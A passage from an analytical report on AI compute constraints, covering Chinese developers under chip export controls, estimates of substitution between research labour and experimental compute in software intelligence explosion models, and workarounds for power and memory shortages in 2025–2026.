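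These measures reduced the time chips spent waiting but not the number of operations needed, so they would not appear in most estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Other changes saved arithmetic or memory. V3 used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its training. It also used an attention method introduced with V2 in May 2024, which had cut the memory needed for earlier tokens by 93% compared with DeepSeek's model before V2.

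DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The reported chip-hours are plausible, because the 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which would mean the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed. But the cost excludes earlier research, trial runs, salaries and data. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that final training runs take about a tenth of research compute at OpenAI, and a similar share at Chinese companies. At that ratio, the compute behind V3 would have cost closer to $56 million. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for its reasoning model R1 covers only the extra training on top of V3.

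Meta had used about 11 times as many operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before V3, but V3 scored higher on most of the tests DeepSeek published. This comparison makes DeepSeek's progress look faster than it was because it starts from an inefficient model. Meta's model was dense, and the critic in the MIRI discussion describes it as widely regarded as an inefficient use of compute.

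Other Chinese developers trained on a similar scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations in 2025 by the 6ND rule, and the largest Qwen3 model that Alibaba released for download took about 4.8 × 10^24 by the same rule. Moonshot used Muon as its optimiser, the procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. In Moonshot's smaller experiments, Muon had needed roughly half as much compute as the standard method.

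It is less clear that the controls caused these inventions. The work on connections between chips was a direct response to the H800's slower links. But American developers were also using mixtures of experts and 8-bit training, and every company benefits from lower costs. A Chinese developer with plenty of H100s might have made many of the same changes.

### How far behind

Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models reached a given score on its capabilities index an average of 7 months after American ones. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, using outside data, reported in December 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 8 months behind closed ones. By then, most of the best open models were Chinese.

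The gap did not close in early 2026. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model, released in April, was about three to six months behind the leading American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, estimated that it was about eight months behind. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the capabilities index in September 2026, with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

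A developer that matches a model seven months later with a tenth of the compute used to train it has reduced the compute needed at a rate of 52-fold a year. That rate is within MIRI's range for catching up but far above the central estimates of progress at the frontier. Either Chinese developers had more compute than their published training runs suggest, or they got something from the leaders that substituted for compute.

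### Other explanations for the short lag

Chinese developers still had access to good chips. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and the H800s used for V3 were legal when Nvidia sold them. V3 therefore shows what a developer can do with slightly weakened chips, but not what one could do without advanced chips.

Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which the rules generally allowed. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's banned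 Blackwell chips. No public evidence confirms that claim, but if it is true, DeepSeek's recent models are weaker evidence of how well a company can cope with a chip shortage.

Training on other models' answers is another possible substitute for compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has said that its pretraining data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models, but that it did not add such text deliberately.

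Even 150,000 exchanges contain very little text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3. They could still matter in the later stages of training, where each good example has a much larger effect. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most written with R1, to teach smaller models much of R1's ability to reason. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the catching up came from such copying.

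Published research also helped, in both directions. Chinese developers started from Google's Transformer and from scaling laws published by OpenAI and Google's subsidiary DeepMind. OpenAI published few details of its reasoning model o1 but showed that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek then published its own methods, which American companies were free to use.

Chinese developers say they lack compute. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute for the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. If he was right, the best Chinese developers were behind in algorithms as well as chips at the time.

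In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute and said it planned to use more. When it released V4, DeepSeek said a shortage of advanced chips limited how many users the larger version could serve. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. DeepSeek's remarks about knowledge and service are specific and fit what is known about its models, although a company that is behind has an obvious reason to blame its suppliers.

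### Following a frontier and setting one

Better algorithms, together with what they learned from the leading developers, have let Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the training compute or less. A severe chip shortage has delayed developers who want a capability that already exists, but it hasn't prevented them from reaching it. The shortage may hurt more when a developer has to serve many users, since training a model with less compute doesn't supply the chips to run it.

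No Chinese model led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and the end of 2025. Compute is a likely reason, because two of a follower's best substitutes for it don't work for a leader. The first, distillation, requires a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability without making a higher level possible at the same compute. The second is adopting scale-dependent algorithms that others have discovered. Gundlach and colleagues find that the advantage of these algorithms may look modest in small experiments, so they are hard to discover without large ones. Once a leader has published such a method, a follower can adopt it without repeating the search.

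Money, experience and access to customers could also explain why American companies stayed ahead. The controls began just as spending on AI took off in the United States, and no one can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them. The evidence here that followers can manage with less compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that leaders cannot.

A worldwide shortage of compute would differ from export controls because it would slow the leaders whose work the followers draw on. Those leaders could not get the 16- to 60-fold yearly savings that come from catching up. They would have to rely on the rate of savings at the frontier, which most of the estimates put at 2.5- to 10-fold a year, and part of that came from growth in compute.

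## Researchers in place of experimental compute

Developers find better algorithms largely by experiment. To test a new design, a researcher trains small models with and without it, then larger ones to see whether any improvement persists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

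AI systems already do part of the work of human researchers. If they could do all of it, a developer might have the equivalent of millions of researchers but the same number of chips for experiments. In the optimistic case, AI improves its own software, which makes it better at research, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it can happen depends partly on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experimental compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of progress.

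### An estimate borrowed from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other industries. In 2014, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing was about 0.7. If AI research is similar, and compute and labour have equal weight, even unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. New ideas also get harder to find. Once research nears its maximum speed, extra labour can no longer make up for this, and progress slows. The Epoch AI researchers concluded that an explosion would end before software had become ten times as efficient.

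Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, can't tell where the tenfold figure comes from, but he considers the general argument the best objection to a software explosion. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ, the exponent in the CES formula, run from −1.2 to −0.15, or σ between 0.45 and 0.87. The maximum speed would then be 2 to 100 times today's. He thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1.

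One of his reasons is that σ tends to be higher in the long run, as it was for energy after the oil shocks. He expects fast-thinking AIs to reorganise their research within days or weeks. But much of the adjustment to expensive oil was building and testing equipment. AIs would similarly have to train models to test a new way of doing research, and thinking faster doesn't make a fixed number of chips train models faster.

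Scarcity might still steer research in a helpful direction. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that growing compute may have led developers to algorithms that work best at large scale. Under a lasting shortage, developers might instead find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. This would be the same kind of directed technical change that followed the oil shocks, and it could take just as much trial and error.

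Davidson also offers a thought experiment in which labour replaces compute entirely, because enough AIs could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic by thinking it through. He grants that this is impractical. The AIs' thinking would itself use chips. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, so doing a single multiplication this way takes at least 200 billion times as much arithmetic as doing it directly.

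His point about experiments needing less compute is stronger. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Sceptics reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller ones. He adds that the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

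That record is good evidence against a σ of zero, because fewer such experiments would then have slowed progress. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and may have made up for the missing experiments. Small experiments can also miss the scale-dependent algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

### How fast could unlimited researchers go?

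Davidson bases his preferred range for ρ mostly on his view of the maximum speed of software progress. He asks how much faster software would improve if trillions of ideal AI researchers arrived today. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, choose better ideas and optimise every piece of software. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 gives a maximum of 32 times today's speed, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

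The result depends on the equal weights. If compute makes up two thirds of research costs, a ρ of −0.2 gives a maximum speed of only 7.6, and a maximum of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Someone who shares Davidson's intuition about speed should then put ρ closer to zero. For anyone who doesn't share it, the range is not independent evidence, because it only restates that intuition as values of ρ.

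Davidson also points out that the manufacturing estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the typical one. The median guess was six times. A σ of 0.7 would allow no more than that even with unlimited labour, so if the guess is roughly right, the manufacturing estimate is too low. Presumably the best researchers also choose better experiments, which gets more out of the same compute.

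His last reply is that a developer needs only one way of improving AI that avoids large experiments. The developer might, for instance, generate better training data or write better software to help a finished model use tools. This is reasonable, but generating data takes plenty of inference compute on the same scarce chips.

Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He argues that the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the CES formula, the speeds at the two ends of his range already differ threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

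Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) goes further and assumes a σ of exactly 1, with compute held fixed. It bases its estimate of the initial gain partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labour by 900. They expected AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so a fivefold speed-up overall would mean a tenfold speed-up in software. After including other evidence, it estimates a software speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

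We can't tell from that median whether the speed-up has a ceiling. An eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour fits a σ of 1 if labour has a weight of 0.31, in which case progress could speed up without limit as labour grew. It fits a σ of about 0.8 equally well if labour and compute have equal weights, but then progress could never exceed about 15 times today's speed.

Forethought also cites interviews in which AI researchers said that with a tenth of their compute they would work 40% more slowly. That estimate is hard to reconcile with what developers spend on compute. If compute contributes two thirds of research output at the margin, losing nine tenths of it would cut speed by 60% even if labour and compute were perfect substitutes, and by more if they were imperfect ones. Either the researchers underestimate how much they rely on compute, or developers buy more for research than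 cost minimisation would justify.

### Inferring σ from developers' budgets

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* replaces the borrowed estimate with data from AI developers. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

Ȧ = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is a CES function of research compute K and research labour L. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for further improvements, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A while K stays fixed. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on σ. In the table, γ is the weight of compute.

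| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 | fixed compute caps research effort, so extra labour eventually stops helping |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | extra labour always helps, in proportion to its weight |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | labour alone can sustain research |

Suppose, for illustration, that φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and γ is two thirds. The left-hand sides are then 0.5, 0.73 and 1.2, so an explosion occurs only if σ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

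These conditions assume that better algorithms supply more AI researchers but don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they do both equally, as Davidson's reply suggests, doubling A doubles both inputs to F. With constant returns, F doubles as well, and growth is explosive whenever φ + λ exceeds 1, whatever the value of σ. This result requires the compute needed per experiment to fall as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher. Experiments on models of a fixed ability must also remain informative as the largest models get better, which is what the sceptics dispute.

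To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each developer chose the cheapest mix of compute and labour, which implies

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

Here H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is σ, estimated at 2.58. An alternative version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a developer could run at the size of its largest models, and estimates σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

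An example shows how the same data can lead to such different answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a developer doubles its staff while using 100 times as much compute for both training and research. Each operation is now cheaper, but a frontier-sized experiment needs 100 times as many, so it costs ten times as much.

| | Counting operations | Counting frontier experiments |
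|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls to 1/10 | rises 10-fold |
| Amount per employee | rises 50-fold | falls by half |
| Implied σ | 1.7 | 0.3 |

In both columns, the developer spends ten times as much on research compute and twice as much on wages, so compute's share of the budget rises. A rising share implies a σ above 1 if the input is getting cheaper and below 1 if it is getting more expensive.

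Whitfill and Wu don't commit to either version. They have better data for the version that counts operations. However, if that version were correct, accounting for training compute should not change the estimate, yet doing so lowers σ from 2.58 to −0.10.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to changes in data and method. With data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu change how they calculate the price of compute, it falls to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. Neither result clearly supports a σ above 1, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

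### The assumed number of experiments

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every developer in every year. The number of frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant, so it never changes in their data.

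So the estimate of −0.10 does not measure how developers responded when frontier experiments became scarcer or more plentiful. For a given amount of training compute, only the number of employees can differ. A σ near zero means that developers with similar training compute had similar numbers of employees, whatever the relative price of labour and compute. The equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is partly because training compute appears on both sides.

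Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that experiments and other research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs, rather than a third as much. Part of the gap is probably because Epoch AI counts only the run that produced each released model, while The Information's figure for training may include some of the trial runs that prepare for it.

Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant. If it changed, the estimate could be far off, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. In the example above, suppose research compute had grown only 33-fold while training compute grew 100-fold. Counting operations would then give a σ of 1.2 instead of 1.7, and counting frontier experiments would give 0.8 instead of 0.3. If research compute had grown 300-fold, the figures would be 2.2 and −0.2. Developers presumably know how their own ratios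 have changed but haven't published them.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called this evidence inconclusive in September 2026. They question the quality of the data and say it is unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow. They also doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AI and experiments, which depends on how much greater intelligence helps research.

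They therefore avoid choosing a CES function and ask about the effect of a small improvement at today's mix of inputs. Progress accelerates by itself, with human labour and compute held fixed, if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, those 0.065 points raise it by 1%. Because the first term is 1, the extra effort brings another 1% gain in efficiency, which is just enough to keep the process going. The threshold for acceleration is therefore about 15% more research effort per point.

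Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would require about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. The staff reported it in an assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may not be the right gap to use.

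The comparison is fragile. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they become ten times as efficient, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The gain per point also appears to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the latest models. However, a given percentage increase in staff productivity raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because labour is only one of the inputs.

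OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI hasn't said how large the share is, but it must have started at 1% or less. The increase suggests that AI labour has become much more valuable to OpenAI's research. It also means that running these models now takes chips that could be used for experiments. If total research effort is now growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and the 15% threshold is too low.

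Even with this condition, we still need to know σ. If labour and experimental compute are complements, each further improvement in AI adds less to research effort as experiments become scarce, so a developer could exceed the threshold for a while and then fall below it.

One test by METR suggests that AI labour can run into diminishing returns quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on inference and experiments. Contributors to the same project estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run and don't show whether the agents lacked compute or ran out of good ideas.

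### Automating more of the research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models that measure research labour as a single quantity. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than any leading expert. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61 between them.

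In this model, AI progress speeds up research by increasing both the share of tasks that AI can do and the output of each chip on those tasks. An explosion requires both to grow fast enough. The tasks left to people limit the pace of research if only output per chip grows, and the developer has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks if only the share grows.

Low substitutability doesn't rule out an explosion here, because the limit on research output can rise as AI takes over more tasks. With unlimited AI labour, output is limited by the tasks that only people can do. At a σ of 0.61, halving the share of those tasks raises the limit almost sixfold. A CES function with fixed weights can't represent this change, which is a good reason not to infer a permanent maximum speed from a single value of σ.

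Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. An explosion requires a return above 1 for both the share of tasks AI can do, where the return is about 3.5, and output per chip, where it is 1.07.

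To allow for uncertainty in the inputs, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about output per chip accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, the largest share, while uncertainty about σ accounted for only 2%.

But this σ measures how well one research task can replace another, not how well researchers can replace experiments. The model only includes the compute that runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli states that it leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute. Better AI can shrink the share of work that needs people, but that doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to train a test model. If experiments are also an essential input, they could stop an explosion even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

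### Measuring σ directly

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of budget data, in which prices, staff numbers and training compute all change together. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI agents instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

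The survey could show whether σ is close to zero, because if it is, managers would say that extra researchers add almost nothing. But it couldn't distinguish a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1, because doubling the researchers has almost the same effect in both cases.

A hundredfold increase in labour would clearly distinguish a σ of 1 from a σ of 0.7, since progress would be about two and a half times as fast at 1. A company couldn't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents on a small research problem. The agents would have to run on extra chips, so that the compute for experiments stayed constant. The company would also need to test the resulting algorithms on large models, since a gain on small ones may not carry over.

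## Getting around shortages of power and memory chips in 2025 and 2026

Research, training and answering questions all run on chips, which need electricity and fast memory. Both ran short in 2025 and 2026.

### Power plants beside the data centre

American utilities can't connect data centres as fast as developers build them, because a large connection requires lengthy studies and often new lines and transformers. Requests for 200 megawatts or more take more than 55 months, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Many developers therefore plan to generate their own power. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counts 46 American data centres with plans for 56 gigawatts of on-site generation (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). That is about 30% of all planned data centre capacity, and developers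 announced most of it in 2025.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the announced gas plants totalled more than 115 GW by October 2026, with only a small fraction of the projects running or under construction. Announcements are a poor guide to future capacity because developers often pursue several sites and intend to build on only one.

The first obstacle was a shortage of large gas turbines. Manufacturers quoted waits of up to five to seven years, about as long as the wait for a grid connection. Developers turned to smaller, less efficient machines. Jacobs gives some of the quantities, mostly from the suppliers, in *AI data centers are turning to jet engines and diesel*.

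| Machine | Supplier | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from aircraft engines | GE Vernova | nearly 1 GW for OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas |
| 50-megawatt turbines built around Boeing 747 engine cores | ProEnergy | over 1 GW sold |
| Turbines nearly identical to a planned supersonic jet's engines | Boom Supersonic | about 1.2 GW ordered |
| Diesel generators | Cummins | over 39 GW sold to data centres, traditionally for backup |

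*US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, June 2026) says that getting around the turbine shortage had been much easier than many people feared. It forecasts that on-site plants will power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. Ontiveros and Orejas's firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on this industry, and the forecast depends on plants that mostly don't exist yet. The developer Crusoe has already built a 300-megawatt gas plant at the Stargate site in Abilene to supplement a limited grid supply, according to *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026).

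On-site power is expensive. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that Meta could pay $140 to $160 per megawatt-hour for gas power in New Albany, Ohio. I have this figure only second-hand, from Perfscience's *Why off-grid gas power is rising*, so it needs confirmation. At $150 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of power for a year costs about $1.3 billion. If grid power cost half as much, on-site power would cost about $0.7 billion a year more. Cleanview says an AI data centre can earn as much as $10–12 billion per gigawatt, presumably per year. Opening a year earlier could bring in more revenue than ten years of that extra cost, although much of the revenue has to pay for chips.

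On-site generation has therefore mostly replaced one constraint with others. Developers who avoid the grid queue need turbines or engines, a large gas pipeline and permits. xAI has used dozens of turbines in Memphis since 2024, some without permits, and is still in legal disputes over them. Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026), in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers*, argue that connecting to the grid is cheaper and cleaner, and can be fast enough.

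The search for power also affects where developers build. Epoch AI lists gas plants with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, including one in Maryland that produces 2% of what it could in a year. A utility in central Ohio paused new connections in March 2023, but developers kept building around New Albany, partly because natural gas was nearby.

### Using the grid outside its busiest hours

Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the capacity is idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues, which found that the existing American grid could supply another 76 GW if new data centres cut their use at peak times by the equivalent of 22 hours a year, losing about 0.25% of their yearly computation. Norris and colleagues didn't check whether local lines could carry the power to particular sites, so the usable amount is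 probably smaller.

Practical tests have been small. In May 2025, Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 chips in Phoenix by 25% for three hours during high demand, while the most urgent jobs continued. That August, Google agreed with two utilities to reduce some of its AI work at peak times.

Batteries can cover the same hours without slowing the chips. xAI's Memphis site installed about 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries alongside a grid connection of similar size. Batteries only store power that a grid or generator has already supplied, so they can carry a site through a short peak but not a long shortage.

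### Training across distant sites

A developer who can't get enough power at one site can split a training run across several. In conventional training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. All the groups then average their adjustments before the next step, so the connections between them must be very fast.

Epoch AI calculated what it would take to train one model with 10 GW of power spread over 23 sites. For a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, each training step would take about five seconds. To exchange the adjustments to the model in less than a quarter of a second, neighbouring sites would need links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. These exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The 4,800-kilometre network, which nobody has built, would cost about $410 million,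 compared with about $240 billion for the data centres and their computers.

The alternative is to exchange data less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for H steps on different text.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find how far each has moved.
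3. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
4. Every site continues from the updated model.

Exchanging data every H steps instead of every step cuts the total sent by a factor of H. A later version sends the model in fragments while training continues, so the links never have to carry the whole model at once. Decoupled DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), also lets sites continue without waiting for slow or broken ones. In Google's simulation of eight data centres, it reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reports that Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

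Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections. Participants earned rewards for contributing computing power. Each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. This shrank a full update from 288 gigabytes, at 32 bits per parameter, to about 2 gigabytes. Participants kept most of what they hadn't sent and added it to later updates.

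These savings come with a loss of efficiency, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. Google's newer results are better. With eight groups of chips, its models averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, against 64.4% with conventional training, and the scores remained similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters. However, test scores can hide a small loss of efficiency, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still treats poorer averaging as a central limitation of the method.

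If Epoch AI's estimate holds for more sites, 23 sites would lose a factor of about 1.8, so 10 GW would do the work of roughly 5.5 GW. A company that can spend $410 million on cables should then prefer them to infrequent exchanges, which make more sense for developers who can't build such a network.

Methods like Decoupled DiLoCo also limit the damage from broken chips. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Decoupled DiLoCo did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue without the broken parts. (Google's announcement instead gives 27%, the figure for conventional training that has to stop.) But the simulated chips may fail more often than real ones. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours in Meta's training runs, or one per chip every 5.4 years.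 At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 220,000 simulated ones. In Google's simulation, conventional training on that many chips does useful work 80% to 88% of the time, so the new method's advantage would be much smaller.

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. Training the model on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token), roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The model was trained on little more than half as much text as Meta's Llama 2 70B, and scored about as well on some tests and worse on others.

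Leading companies have reported larger training runs over shorter distances. Meta trained its Muse models on Prometheus, a cluster of linked buildings in New Albany that now contains hundreds of thousands of chips, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. The network supplier DriveNets (2026) says it has joined two clusters 52 miles apart into one, but its announcement describes a comparison between small groups of chips, not the training of a large model. No public evidence yet shows a leading model trained across distant regions.

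Splitting a training run across sites eases the shortage of large sites but not of power, since the total power needed stays the same or rises. It can also use power that is available only part of the time. In another of Google's tests, extra chips joined and left a small training run to imitate cheap night-time capacity. Doubling the number of chips for half the work cut the training time by 25%, while conventional training took slightly longer with the extra chips than without them.

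### More computation per watt

Replacing old chips saves power at any site. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. Even with that improvement, if total computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, the power it needs will grow about 2.4-fold a year. With a fixed power supply, better chips alone would let computing capacity grow only about 40% a year once the whole fleet had caught up with the efficiency trend.

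Reducing waste inside data centres can provide only a limited amount of extra computing. Epoch AI's cost figures imply that about 7.5 GW of its 10 GW would reach the computers, with cooling and other equipment using the rest. Even eliminating that overhead would provide only a third more computing. Meta's pretraining runs already did useful work more than 85% of the time, so perfect reliability would increase that time by at most 18%.

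Software can save much more on a particular task. Google reported in August 2025 that the energy used for a typical text question to its Gemini assistant had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of changes to its models. The figure is Google's own and covers only text questions. Google's total demand for power may not fall, because it can use the savings to answer more questions or give longer answers.

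### Why large models run short of memory

In 2025 analysts expected power to be the main limit on new AI data centres, and few foresaw a memory shortage, according to Mint's *The global memory-chip shortage will cost us all*. Three companies make more than 90% of memory chips, and new factories won't add much supply until 2028. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. These figures imply that the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level.

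AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM placed beside the processor. Sharma (2026) explains in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* that making one bit of HBM takes the factory capacity for about three bits of ordinary memory. Making more HBM for AI therefore reduces the supply of memory for other uses.

Memory speed matters because a chip running a dense model has to read all the model's parameters from memory for each token it generates. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits fills 70 gigabytes. An H200 chip reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so it can read all those parameters at most about 69 times a second. Serving several users at once raises total output, because each reading can produce one token for every user.

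But each user also needs memory for the context, meaning the text so far. The model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Llama 3.1 70B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers. At 16 bits per number, a text of 131,072 tokens takes 43 gigabytes. An H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory can hold the model and only one such text.

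### Three ways to use less high-bandwidth memory

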